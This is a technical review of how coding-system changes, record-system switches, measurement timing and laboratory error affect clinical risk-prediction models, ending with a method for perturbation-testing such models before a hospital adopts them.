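Grouping codes does not remove errors in them. Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, converted ICD-9 codes through the GEMs and grouped all diagnoses into blocks of related ICD-10 codes to predict dementia in 6,794 Americans. They changed between 5% and 30% of the yes-or-no values and refitted the models. The AUROC fell as the errors increased. With 5% of values changed at random, the average of the ten largest logistic regression weights fell from 0.75 to 0.24.

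Changing 5% of the values has a much larger effect when a diagnosis is rare. If 2% of patients have a condition, flipping 5% of the values gives a false diagnosis to 4.9% of all patients and leaves a true one in 1.9%, so only 28% of the recorded diagnoses are real. The weight for tuberculosis, which few Americans have, fell from 0.83 to 0.05. Real coding errors are more often omissions, which dilute a rare diagnosis much less. The ten weights were also the largest in the original data, and some were probably large by chance. The experiment suggests that small error rates can hide a rare risk factor, but real coding errors would probably weaken its weight less than the experiment did.

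### Foundation models and shared codes

A foundation model for health records learns general patterns from the code sequences of many patients, and developers then adapt it to particular predictions. Because such models often take tens of thousands of codes as inputs, a mismatch in codes between sites affects them directly. Many hospitals convert their codes to the OMOP vocabulary, a shared list that covers more than nine million medical codes. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedRep* that hospitals can still choose different OMOP entries for nearly the same thing. For example, an aspirin 100 mg tablet has one entry as a generic product and another under the manufacturer's name.

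One study trained models on the Boston records in MIMIC-IV and tested them on patients from Stanford and Seoul National University Hospital. The Boston vocabulary lacked 18.8% of the entries in the Stanford patients' histories and 35.9% of those in the Seoul patients' histories.

MedRep provides ready-made embeddings for about 1.8 million OMOP entries, including many that never appear in the training records. A language model writes a short description of each entry, and a second model turns the description into a list of numbers, the embedding. A third step adjusts the embedding using the links between entries in the OMOP vocabulary. During training, the software also randomly replaces some codes with one of their 30 closest neighbours, so that the prediction model learns to handle near-synonyms.

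For Med-BERT, one of the foundation models in the study, this raised the average AUROC at the outside hospitals from 0.715 to 0.771, while the AUROC on Boston test patients rose from 0.855 to 0.865. The gap between Boston and the other hospitals therefore shrank from 0.140 to 0.094, about two thirds of its original size. The averages leave out predictions of long hospital stays in Seoul, for which every model had an AUROC below 0.6. Unknown codes are evidently only one of several obstacles to moving such models between countries.

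In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) converted the codes with a fixed dictionary. They built it from official conversion tables, then added matches that a language model proposed for local Taiwanese codes, discarding those with low confidence. They left codes without a match unchanged. Their model, EHR-FM, predicts chronic diseases a year ahead and was trained on data from more than 3 million patients in Taiwan and 2 million in the United States.

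The dictionary maps 18,662 ICD-9 codes to 16,418 ICD-10 codes, which are at most 23% of the codes in ICD-10-CM. The converted records contain no examples of the other codes. Because the Taiwanese data end in 2013, a patient with diabetes and hypoglycaemia may appear in the training data with two codes, while a recent American patient has one combined code. The model can learn that the combined code means the same as the two separate codes only if enough records contain it.

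Before conversion, more than 20% of the codes in a Stanford test set did not match EHR-FM's vocabulary. After conversion, with between 1 and 128 local examples of each disease, EHR-FM predicted new diagnoses better in nearly every comparison than a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. The evidence that conversion itself helped is weaker. With the amount of training data held constant, adding converted Taiwanese records to a small American data set raised the average AUROC on American patients from 0.910 to 0.912. No reported comparison includes the same model trained on unconverted codes, so the size and variety of the data may explain much of EHR-FM's success.

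The two projects also got different results from describing codes in words. MedRep's descriptions improved predictions at hospitals with unfamiliar codes. Sun and colleagues found that replacing codes with their names made breast cancer predictions worse. A model trained from scratch on text had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.918 for one trained on codes. Descriptions probably help most with codes that are missing from the training data and less with codes that a dictionary has already converted.

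Code descriptions and official tables don't show local coding habits. Zhou, Tong and colleagues (*Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data*, 2025) therefore combined descriptions and medical knowledge with summaries of which codes appear together at each of seven institutions in the United States and France. They tested the result by matching the Veterans Administration's local laboratory codes to the standard LOINC codes. The correct match ranked first for 74.2% of the codes, compared with at most 62.2% for other methods, and was in the top ten for 90.7%. At that accuracy, a person still has to review the matches, but software can shorten the list of candidates.

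### The move to ICD-11

ICD-11, the WHO's eleventh revision of the classification, came into effect on 1 January 2022, but each country decides when to adopt it, and American hospitals still use ICD-10-CM. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) studies software that assigns codes to clinical notes. It describes ICD-11 as a major change still to come and states that models trained for one version do not transfer to others. Training on several versions together improved the software's predictions, especially for rare codes.

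ICD-11 could be harder to convert than ICD-10-CM because it lets coders build a diagnosis from several codes, with a main code for the disease and others for details such as severity. A model with one input per code would treat each part as a separate fact, and hospitals that add fewer details would appear to have different patients. Countries will also switch at different times, so a model that several countries share may receive codes from two ICD versions for years.

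Hospitals know the date of a national coding switch in advance, unlike the dates of most other changes in their data. Before the switch, they could have staff code a sample of visits in both systems to learn how their own coders use the new codes. American researchers had few visits coded both ways in 2015, so Nelson and colleagues had to infer coding habits from weekly totals.

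## How record systems and measurement schedules change a model's inputs

Unlike the 2015 coding switch, a change of record system happens on a date each hospital chooses, has no official conversion tables, and can affect heart rate and blood pressure data as well as diagnoses. Even when two hospitals label their data identically, their staff may measure patients at different times and intervals, and many models use this timing as an input.

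### The 2008 system change at a Boston hospital

Intensive care software gives each kind of measurement an item number. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its system, Philips CareVue, with one called MetaVision, and heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model with an input for item 211 receives no heart rate from MetaVision, although nurses still record it. The new system also divides some measurements differently. It has separate item numbers for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose, but only one for white cell count, which had three in CareVue.

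In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how much model performance fell as records changed over time. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of one hospital's intensive care records from 2001 to 2012. The public version hides the true dates, so researchers usually mix all the years together. Nestor's team obtained the real years under a special agreement, which let them train models on earlier years and test them on later ones.

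The researchers used 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each at least 36 hours long. From the first 24 hours, the models took seven demographic inputs and hourly averages of 181 laboratory results and vital signs. The models predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care, as 7.4% did, or stay longer than three days. For each year from 2003 onwards, the researchers trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

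The table gives the results for predicting death with the 181 raw items and with the same items merged into 68 clinical concepts. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequential data, and GRU-D also accounts for gaps between measurements. The largest drop is the difference between the results in the first test year and those in the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw → merged | Largest drop, raw → merged |
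|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.13 → 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.07 |

With raw items, performance fell sharply in 2008. Although the team retrained the models every year, most did not recover quickly, probably because records from the old system still made up most of the training data. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data.

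The usual method of mixing the years hid the problem. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when the years were mixed and an average of 0.76 in the chronological test. With merged concepts, the figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

About 135 patients died in an average year, which gives a yearly AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.02. The fall of 0.29 is therefore far too large to be chance, but part of the random forest's remaining drop of 0.06 after merging could be. The LSTM still lost 0.13 after merging. Merging also helped in a way unrelated to the system change, by cutting the share of empty hourly values from over 90% to 78%. It raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.85 even when the years were shuffled.

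### Why clinicians' groupings worked and automatic ones did not

Experts built the 68 concepts by listing the items that measure the same quantity, converting their values to a common unit and averaging them. Items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", so the model's input still represented the same quantity when the record system changed.

The team also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many columns of data with fewer weighted sums that preserve most of the variation among the training records. They reduced each hour's data to 68 sums, to match the number of clinical concepts. The models did worse over time with PCA than with the raw items.

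PCA finds columns that vary together, but it has no information about what they mean. In training data from before 2008, the column for item 220045, the new code for heart rate, is empty in every record. Because the column does not vary, PCA gives it no weight, and after the switch the patient's heart rate no longer reaches the model. Retraining on both periods does not solve the problem, because hardly any patient has both the old and new heart rate items, so the data don't show that the two measure the same thing. Nestor and colleagues had similar results with UMAP, a non-linear compression method, and found that even small changes in the data from year to year made the models obsolete.

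A third automatic method matched each item's name to entries in a large medical thesaurus and grouped items that shared an entry. With these groups, logistic regression and GRU-D kept some of their performance after the switch, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. An item could match several entries, so some groups were less clean than those the experts made.

Manual merging relies on an expert-made list of one hospital's item numbers, so another hospital would need its own list. Merging also hides differences between measurements, since finger-stick and laboratory glucose become one input although their readings may differ. If the mix of devices changes, the merged input's values can shift while its label stays the same.

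Converting records to the OMOP layout lets hospitals share part of this work, but people still have to write the links. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) describes a project that expanded the library of links to OMOP from openEHR, another standard for storing records. The library had previously covered a limited subset of the available record templates.

Matching input definitions across sites does not guarantee that a model will transfer. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes an attempt to move a blood pressure model between MIMIC-III and eICU, a database of intensive care stays from many American hospitals. The researchers kept only 16 inputs, all with identical definitions in both databases and no missing values, and the transfer still failed. They suspect differences in patients, measurement protocols and unrecorded circumstances, but could not separate these causes in their experiment.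 Even in the database where they built it, the model explained only about a quarter of the variation in blood pressure.

### Time resolution

Patients' measurements arrive at irregular times, while most models need a fixed number of inputs. Developers therefore divide each patient's stay into windows of equal length, often one or four hours, and average the results within each window. A new record system can store values more or less often than the old one, and *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) notes that recording procedures affect the level of detail in the data and change over time. The software that prepares the inputs can also use different windows at different sites.

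The choice of window can change a patient's apparent course. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose a patient arrives at 2 a.m. and has six lactate results over the next 12 hours:

| Hours after arrival | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The lactate peaks after about eight hours, then falls steadily as the patient responds to treatment. The next table summarises the series in three ways. The trend is the difference between the last two available values, divided by the length of the window.

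| | Hourly windows | Four-hour windows from arrival | Four-hour windows from midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window averages | 2.0, 3.0, 6.4, 5.2, 4.0, 2.8 | 2.0, 3.0, 4.6 | 2.0, 3.0, 5.8, 3.4 |
| Maximum | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Trend (mmol/L per hour) | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

When a patient's lactate peaks and then starts to recover, the trend a model receives can depend on when the measurement windows begin. If four-hour windows start at arrival, the last one can include both the peak and the recovery, so lactate appears to be rising. If they start at midnight, it can appear to be falling. Two hospitals that both report "four-hourly lactate" can therefore show opposite trends for the same patient.

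The hourly mean is higher than the four-hourly means because doctors tested the patient most often when the lactate was high. If the software first fills each empty hour with the last known result, as many pipelines do, the hourly mean falls from 3.9 to 3.1.

Suppose a logistic model trained on hourly data has a weight of 0.4 per mmol/L of the maximum. If it estimates this patient's risk at 20% from the hourly maximum of 6.4 mmol/L, the estimate falls to 11% with the four-hourly maximum of 4.6 mmol/L.

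Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured such distortions in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients receiving insulin. Averaging within time windows often hid episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar. It also reversed the order of events. In 39,342 cases, staff increased the insulin after a high glucose result, with a median delay of 14 minutes. A common way of preparing such data pairs each window's treatment with the glucose from the window before. If the high result and the dose increase fall into the same window, the dose increase then appears to come before the rise in glucose.

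More than 70% of the pairs were reversed in this way, even with one-hour windows. This is expected, because two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance (1 − 14/60) of falling within the same hour and a 94% chance of falling within the same four-hour window.

Frost and colleagues also trained models on altered data from virtual diabetes patients, and performance fell by up to 60%. Those models chose insulin doses, so the figure does not apply to risk prediction. Distorted records still matter for any risk model that uses both treatments and test results as inputs.

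Longer windows are less often empty and contain more readings to average, and averaging four readings halves the random error. According to the documentation of *SurvBench* (2025), a set of tools for preparing intensive care data that defaults to six four-hour windows, averaging smooths out measurement noise but discards swings in heart rate or blood pressure that may signal danger.

The best window length varies across studies. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), 6-hour windows worked better than 3-, 9- and 12-hour windows for every prediction. In *ReTAMamba* (2026), a combination of one-, two- and four-hour windows did best on three intensive care databases, and adding eight-hour windows brought no further gain. Neither comparison measures the harm when a model trained at one time resolution receives data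 at another.

### Measurement frequency as an input

A model can use the timing of measurements as well as their results. For each test, developers commonly add a count of how often staff measured it, the time since the last measurement, and a missingness flag, which is 1 if there is no result and 0 otherwise. Nestor and colleagues, for example, gave their models the flag and the elapsed time for all 181 items. Researchers call the underlying phenomenon informative presence or informative observation. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods for using it.

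Inputs that reflect how often a patient is measured predict outcomes because staff measure sick patients more often. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). Patients whom anaesthetists had rated severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated healthy.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival over three years. Even a tiny association is statistically significant in so large a group, so a more informative finding is that, for 118 of 174 tests, the time and frequency of the order predicted survival better than the test's result did.

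The hour of a test is informative because hospitals have routines. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, and a test at another time is more likely to mean that staff were concerned about the patient. A hospital with a different timetable would produce different inputs for equally sick patients. Researchers can also mistake such routines for biology. For example, they first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

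Local testing rules can remove the information in whether a test was done. Suppose doctors at hospital A order a lactate test only for the 20% of patients they are worried about. Of those patients, 25% die, compared with 5% of the rest. A model whose only input is whether the test was done estimates these risks correctly. Hospital B has equally sick patients but tests everyone on arrival, so the model gives every patient there a 25% risk, although the true average is 9%.

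Measurement habits also change over time within a hospital. At Beth Israel Deaconess, staff suddenly began recording one blood pressure item much more often in 2004, four years before the system change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes a model for bloodstream infections that used test results for the drug ciclosporin. Doctors rarely ordered the test after 2017, so that input was missing for most later patients.

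Using a model can change who gets tested. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, illustrates this with 20,000 simulated patients, 34% of whom had the outcome. Each patient's risk depended on a test result and on a second factor that the records never contained. Doctors tested about half of the patients, and were more likely to test those with a high value of either. A model with the available test results and a flag for missing ones had a c-statistic of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a model with everyone's test result and no flag. The model with the flag did better because doctors' decisions to test partly reflected the unrecorded factor.

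Groenwold then applied the model to patients whom doctors tested for other reasons. When doctors tested everyone, the c-statistic fell to 0.66, and the model overestimated risk by 10 percentage points on average. When they tested a random half, the c-statistic fell to 0.54, barely better than chance.

Multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible values instead of flagging them, kept the c-statistic at 0.66 in the random case. That result is probably too favourable, because the procedure used patients' outcomes to fill the gaps, and a hospital would not know the outcome when it needed the estimate. Without the outcomes, a model that lacks the test for half of its patients should not rank them as well as one with complete data.

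Frequency inputs may also add little before doctors have recognised a problem, which is when a warning would be most useful. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early version of Epic's sepsis model. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 after excluding predictions made once staff had begun to plan treatment. For an updated version, a similar restriction lowered the AUROC only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that such restrictions also change which patients and time points remain, so the difference does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' judgement.

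A lactate order reflects a doctor's suspicion, but another hospital may order the same test routinely. Using such orders as inputs is not data leakage, because they are already in the record when the model runs.

### The 2026 transfer study

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether such inputs still help at other hospitals. The models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III, then tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same Boston hospital, from MIMIC-IV, and on 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in eICU.

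Pike compared three sets of inputs. The smallest had 42, mostly the latest value of each measurement. The second added summaries of severity, trend and variability, for a total of 326, and the third added the frequency and timing of measurements, for a total of 510. Pike had to drop ventilation status for the transfer to eICU because the two databases' definitions of a ventilation period were not comparable. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, was unusable in every model for similar reasons.

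The main measure was log loss, for which lower values are better. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For an estimated risk of 20%, the loss is 1.61 if the patient dies and 0.22 if the patient survives. Giving every eICU patient the average risk of 12.3% would produce a log loss of 0.373.

| Inputs | Same hospital, later years: log loss (AUROC) | 204 other hospitals: log loss (AUROC) |
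|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.298 (0.849) | 0.309 (0.790) |
| Latest values and trends | 0.284 (0.870) | 0.294 (0.819) |
| Latest values, trends and timing | 0.279 (0.876) | 0.295 (0.818) |

Trends improved predictions by about the same amount in both groups. They improved predictions at 91% of the larger eICU hospitals and in all 30 repetitions with resampled training data. Timing inputs helped at the hospital where Pike had trained the models but not elsewhere. They made predictions slightly worse in eICU, by an amount that was within the margin of error when each patient counted equally and just outside it when each hospital did. At individual hospitals, they helped about as often as they hurt.

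Measurement timing is also informative in eICU. When Pike trained models on eICU patients and tested them at eICU hospitals left out of training, timing inputs lowered the log loss by 0.004. They also helped when Pike applied the eICU models to the Boston patients, even after cutting the training group to the size of the original one, but adding the later Boston patients to the original training data produced no clear benefit in eICU. Pike explains this by saying that a model trained at many hospitals learns the patterns they share, while a model trained at one also learns patterns specific to that hospital. This fits the results, but the databases also differ in patients and definitions, so the study cannot prove it.

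To separate the effect of when measurements were taken from the effect of how many there were, Pike deleted the last 12 hours of each eICU patient's measurements and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Deleting the recent measurements raised the log loss more than random deletion did, by 0.007 for the model with trends and by 0.032 for the model with timing inputs. The 0.032 difference is twice the benefit of adding trends. A delayed data feed could have a similar effect, because it removes the most recent measurements first.

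Pike also deleted measurements at random and tried to adapt the eICU models to the sparser records by recalibrating or retraining them. Recalibration adjusts the intercept and slope of a model's estimates, while retraining fits the model again on records with equally few measurements. The table shows how much timing inputs changed the log loss relative to trends alone, with negative numbers where they lowered it.

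| Model | Half of measurements left | A quarter of measurements left |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| Recalibrated | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Retrained | −0.004 | −0.004 |

Retraining restored the full 0.004 benefit. The sparser records still contained useful information about timing, but the original model had been fitted to counts and intervals from denser measurement. A change in assay noise causes the same kind of mismatch. Retraining also made the model specific to the new conditions. After training on a quarter of the measurements, the model with timing inputs had a log loss 0.018 higher on complete records than before retraining.

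These deletions were random, whereas hospitals measure less often in patients who seem stable, so the retraining results may not carry over exactly. When the last 12 hours were missing, the model with timing inputs was still 0.008 worse than the one without them even after recalibration, because a single adjustment to all estimates cannot replace recent information about individual patients.

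## How to test whether predictions stay stable

A perturbation test changes a model's inputs in a controlled, realistic way and measures how its outputs change. Pike's deletion of measurements was one such test, and a hospital can run others on stored records before it adopts a model. Each patient's original estimate serves as the comparison, so the hospital can measure changes in estimated risk and alerts without knowing patient outcomes. It needs outcomes only to measure calibration and discrimination.

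The steps are:

1. List every input with its assay, unit and code version at the development site and the new site.
2. Freeze the model together with the software that prepares its data.
3. Change the raw records before that software processes them.
4. Run the original and the changed records through the same pipeline, which gives two estimates for each patient.
5. Calculate the changes in risk, alerts, calibration and discrimination, for all patients and for subgroups.
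6. Compare the results with limits set before the test.

### Preparing the records and the model

An entry in the list might read: "Creatinine. Development site: Jaffé method, mg/dL, CVA 3.5%. New site: enzymatic method, µmol/L, CVA 6.1%." The laboratory usually has to supply these details. Blank entries also matter because a team cannot simulate a difference it does not know about.

Freezing the model means fixing its weights, the unit tables, the code mappings, the rules for missing values and the alert threshold. Running unchanged records twice is a useful first check, and should give identical estimates. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, did this for software that converts health records into standard formats. They built one synthetic data set four times with different processing settings and got the same 60 output files, byte for byte, each time. Refitting the model after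 each change, as Khademi and colleagues did with altered diagnoses, instead tests how errors in the development data affect the model.

Test changes have to go into the raw records because unit conversion, rounding, range checks and binning all happen before the model receives a value. Noise added to the model's final inputs bypasses these steps. Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults at different stages of their pipeline, and their 55 automatic checks caught all of them. Without the 21 checks that compare one stage with another, the other 34 caught only 13 faults. Catching all 28 is weak evidence because the same team designed the faults and the checks. The drop to 13 is more informative and suggests that checking each stage separately misses many faults.

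### Simulating laboratory error

A realistic simulation needs both scatter and bias:

perturbed result = stored result × (1 + *b*) × (1 + *e*)

The software draws the bias *b* once for each simulated laboratory and the scatter *e* separately for each result. It then rounds each result as the new laboratory would and applies that laboratory's reporting limits.

*EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine* (Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues) recommends taking the size of the scatter from each method's quality-control data. It advises using within-person variation (CVI) only to simulate how a patient's results change over time, not as general noise on a single result. Within-person variation also adds no difference between two sites, because patients' results fluctuate equally at both.

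Stored results already contain the scatter of the laboratory that produced them, so the team should add only the difference in variance. To make records from a laboratory with a CVA of 3.5% resemble those from one with 6.1%, the added scatter is:

√(6.1² − 3.5²) = 5.0%

Adding the full 6.1% would simulate a laboratory with a CVA of √(3.5² + 6.1²) = 7.0%, which neither site has. Adding noise cannot simulate a new laboratory that is more precise than the old one, because nobody can subtract random error from stored results. For this case, Luijken and colleagues suggest adapting simulation-extrapolation, which adds increasing amounts of noise, records the trend in performance and extends that trend back to lower noise levels.

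In the hypothetical model below, scatter with a standard deviation of 5% changes the alerts of about 100 in 10,000 patients on average, and so does a shared bias with the same standard deviation. At some simulated laboratories, however, the bias changes the alerts of more than 200 in 10,000, all in the same direction.

### Testing units

A unit test has three parts. For a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, they are:

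| Change to the record | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the value and the label | 133 µmol/L | Same estimate, apart from rounding |
| Remove the label | 133, no unit | Reject or flag the result |
| Falsify the label | 1.5 µmol/L | Reject or flag the result |

Converting both a value and its unit label tests whether the pipeline reads units. Removing the label shows whether the pipeline uses a default unit without warning, and replacing it with a wrong one shows whether the pipeline checks that the value fits the unit. The team should repeat the test with only a few per cent of records changed, to see whether the checks catch a partial fault. For D-dimer, the test should use a whole batch of results, because a single result in the wrong unit looks plausible.

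Yang and colleagues' software follows rules that would pass most of these tests. It keeps the original value and unit, makes only exact conversions, and flags implausible values without converting them. Its check for mixed units flagged twelve laboratory codes in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, as appearing to mix different kinds of unit, but manual inspection indicated that these were different notations for the same quantity. Hospital staff therefore need to review flagged results, or the pipeline will discard good data.

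A team can practise on synthetic records with known right answers. *PRIME-CVD* (2026) provides a set for cardiovascular risk. It generates clean values for HbA1c, kidney function and blood pressure, then gives them the inconsistent test names and units found in real records.

### Replaying diagnosis codes

A code replay uses the official mappings to convert the codes in old records, runs the model on the original and converted records, and compares the two estimates for each patient. It measures how information lost in the mappings affects the estimates, but it cannot measure changes in how staff choose codes, because staff have not coded the visits again.

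Dual-coded records, in which staff code the same visits in both systems, cover both effects. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* compared ICD-9 data, ICD-10 data and medical charts for nine conditions that accompany heart attacks. The two code systems gave similar frequencies for all nine, but for three, including heart rhythm disorders, both gave lower frequencies than the charts. Agreement between code systems therefore shows that an input is stable, but not that it is correct.

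Individual scores can also differ when the averages are similar. *Updating and Validating the Rheumatic Disease Comorbidity Index* adapted a score for accompanying illnesses to ICD-10-CM. The average score was 2.93 with the old codes and 2.92 with the new ones. But for the 862 patients in both groups, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores, was only 0.71. Since scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, this implies that the difference between a patient's two scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Some of that difference reflects real changes in patients' health, because the scores came from different periods.

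Replayed records should contain only the codes that staff had entered by the time of the prediction. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of backdating diagnoses with 131,007 hospital patients and models that predicted death from information available six hours after admission. When they treated every diagnosis from the stay as if it had been recorded at admission, the model's AUROC was 0.965. Its AUROC fell to 0.642 on records limited to what was known at six hours, while a model trained on such records scored 0.829. A replay with backdated diagnoses would overstate both the model's accuracy and its dependence on codes.

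### Measuring the change

The comparison should include:

- **Mean change in risk:** the average absolute difference between a patient's two estimates, in percentage points.
- **95th percentile change:** the difference that only 5% of patients exceed.
- **Flip rate:** measured at the threshold that the hospital actually uses, with gained and lost alerts counted separately.
- **Calibration intercept and slope, and the c-statistic:** calculated for the original and changed records with the same outcomes.
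- **Subgroup results:** the same measures for patients whom the change is most likely to affect, such as those with kidney disease or a converted code.

Limits on how much a prediction may change should reflect what would harm patients or overload staff. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes a general rule that estimates before and after a change that should not matter must differ by less than 5 percentage points. This rule is simple, but it ignores alert thresholds. A change from 9% to 13% would pass, although it would trigger an alert set at 10%.

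### A hypothetical example

The hospital, model and results in this example are invented. The model predicts death within 30 days. An estimated risk of at least 20% triggers an alert, and the hospital sends a specialist team to the patient. The test uses the stored records of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 died. The model's linear predictor includes 1.5 × ln(creatinine) and adds 0.8 for a heart failure code. The linear predictor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2, both among patients who died and among those who survived. On the original records, the model is perfectly calibrated, has a c-statistic of 0.80 and triggers 1,379 alerts.

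Before the test, the hospital sets these limits:

- The mean change in risk is at most 1 percentage point.
- The flip rate is at most 1.5% overall, about a tenth of the current number of alerts, and at most 5% in any subgroup.
- The calibration intercept is between −0.10 and 0.10, and the slope between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The c-statistic falls by at most 0.01.
- The software rejects or flags results with missing or false units.

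The team then runs six tests:

| Change to the records | Mean change (points) | 95th percentile (points) | Flip rate | Intercept | Slope | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Creatinine with 5% added scatter | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All creatinine results 8% higher | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.0% | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Creatinine in µmol/L, correct label | <0.1 | 0.1 | <0.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
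| Creatinine in µmol/L, no label | Rejected | – | – | – | – | – |
| Creatinine in mg/dL, labelled µmol/L | 3.7 | 14 | 8.1% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Diagnosis codes replayed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The model passes the scatter test but fails the bias test, which represents two laboratories at opposite ends of the desirable limit for creatinine. The bias makes about 200 more patients trigger an alert, although the c-statistic is unchanged. No patient's risk changes by more than 2.9 percentage points, so all 10,000 patients would fall within a 5-point tolerance.

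The falsified label exposes a fault in the pipeline. The software divides each result by 88.4, deletes the resulting tiny values and fills the gaps with the median creatinine from the development data. It gives no error message. Alerts are now triggered for 344 of the 1,000 patients who die, compared with 470 before. The c-statistic falls by only 0.03 because the model's other inputs still work.

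The code replay meets every overall limit but fails for a subgroup. The mapping removes the heart failure code from 300 patients, and the calculation assumes that their original risks were spread like everyone else's. Their average estimated risk falls from 10% to 5.3%, and their alerts drop from 41 to 14, a flip rate of 9%. Predictions for the other 9,700 patients don't change, so the 95th percentile change across all 10,000 patients is zero.

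### Quantitative prediction error analysis

A hospital may need to judge a measurement change before it has any records from the new setting. Luijken and colleagues developed quantitative prediction error analysis for this situation. It has seven steps:

1. State what the model should predict, for whom and from which measurements.
2. Report whether the data used to validate the model were measured in the same way as in the intended setting.
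3. Choose one input that staff will measure differently.
4. Write an equation that relates the two measurements.
5. Search the literature for realistic values of the equation's parameters.
6. Simulate the new measurements and calculate the model's performance.
7. Report the results with the assumptions.

Their example is a model that estimates the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes from age, BMI, triglycerides and fasting glucose. They validated it on 15,464 people who had attended a medical examination programme, 192 of whom developed diabetes. The model initially estimated about twice the observed risk, so the team recalibrated it. They then asked what would happen if people reported their own height and weight instead of having staff measure them:

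BMI(reported) = ψ + θ × BMI(measured) + ε

Drawing on published comparisons, they let ψ vary between −1 and 0 and θ between 0.9 and 1, and gave the noise ε a standard deviation of at most 1.5. In the most extreme scenario, a measured BMI of 25 becomes 0.9 × 25 − 1 = 21.5 before noise is added.

The AUROC was 0.87 after recalibration and hardly changed. Calibration worsened, and in extreme scenarios the model overestimated risk by a factor of about 1.5. Luijken and colleagues judged this unlikely to alter decisions, because the average estimated risk was only about 1%. They saw little reason to run a new study just to update the weight for BMI.

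The overestimation reported in the example is surprising. In every scenario, reported BMI is on average no higher than measured BMI, which should lower the estimates of a model that links higher BMI to higher risk. Understated weight did lower the estimates in the simulation by Rosella and colleagues, so the direction of the error is worth checking before anyone relies on it. The analysis also includes no flip rate. Even if the average risk is 1%, some patients may be near a treatment threshold, where a factor of 1.5 would matter.

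In the team's larger simulation, combined errors sometimes cancelled out. Anyone testing a model should therefore test errors separately as well as together, because errors that cancel out at one hospital may not do so at another.

The method depends on published comparisons of the two measurements, which may not exist. In that case, Luijken and colleagues recommend measuring some patients both ways, which is probably less work than a full validation study. The published version also changes only one input at a time, but in the diabetes example fasting glucose could differ too, because clinics give different fasting instructions and patients follow them to different degrees.

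### Outcome-based limits for laboratory error

A perturbation test can also find the largest laboratory error that a decision can tolerate. *APS calculator*, by Çubukçu, Vanstapel and colleagues, describes a web application that does this for individual laboratory tests. The application sorts stored results into clinical categories, adds random error, sorts them again and counts how many stay in the same category. It repeats this for 331 error sizes from 0% to 33% and reports the largest error that keeps agreement above a chosen level.

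The team applied it to results from a US health survey. The table gives the largest acceptable error, as a relative standard uncertainty, for each of three levels of agreement.

| Test | 90% agreement | 95% agreement | 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
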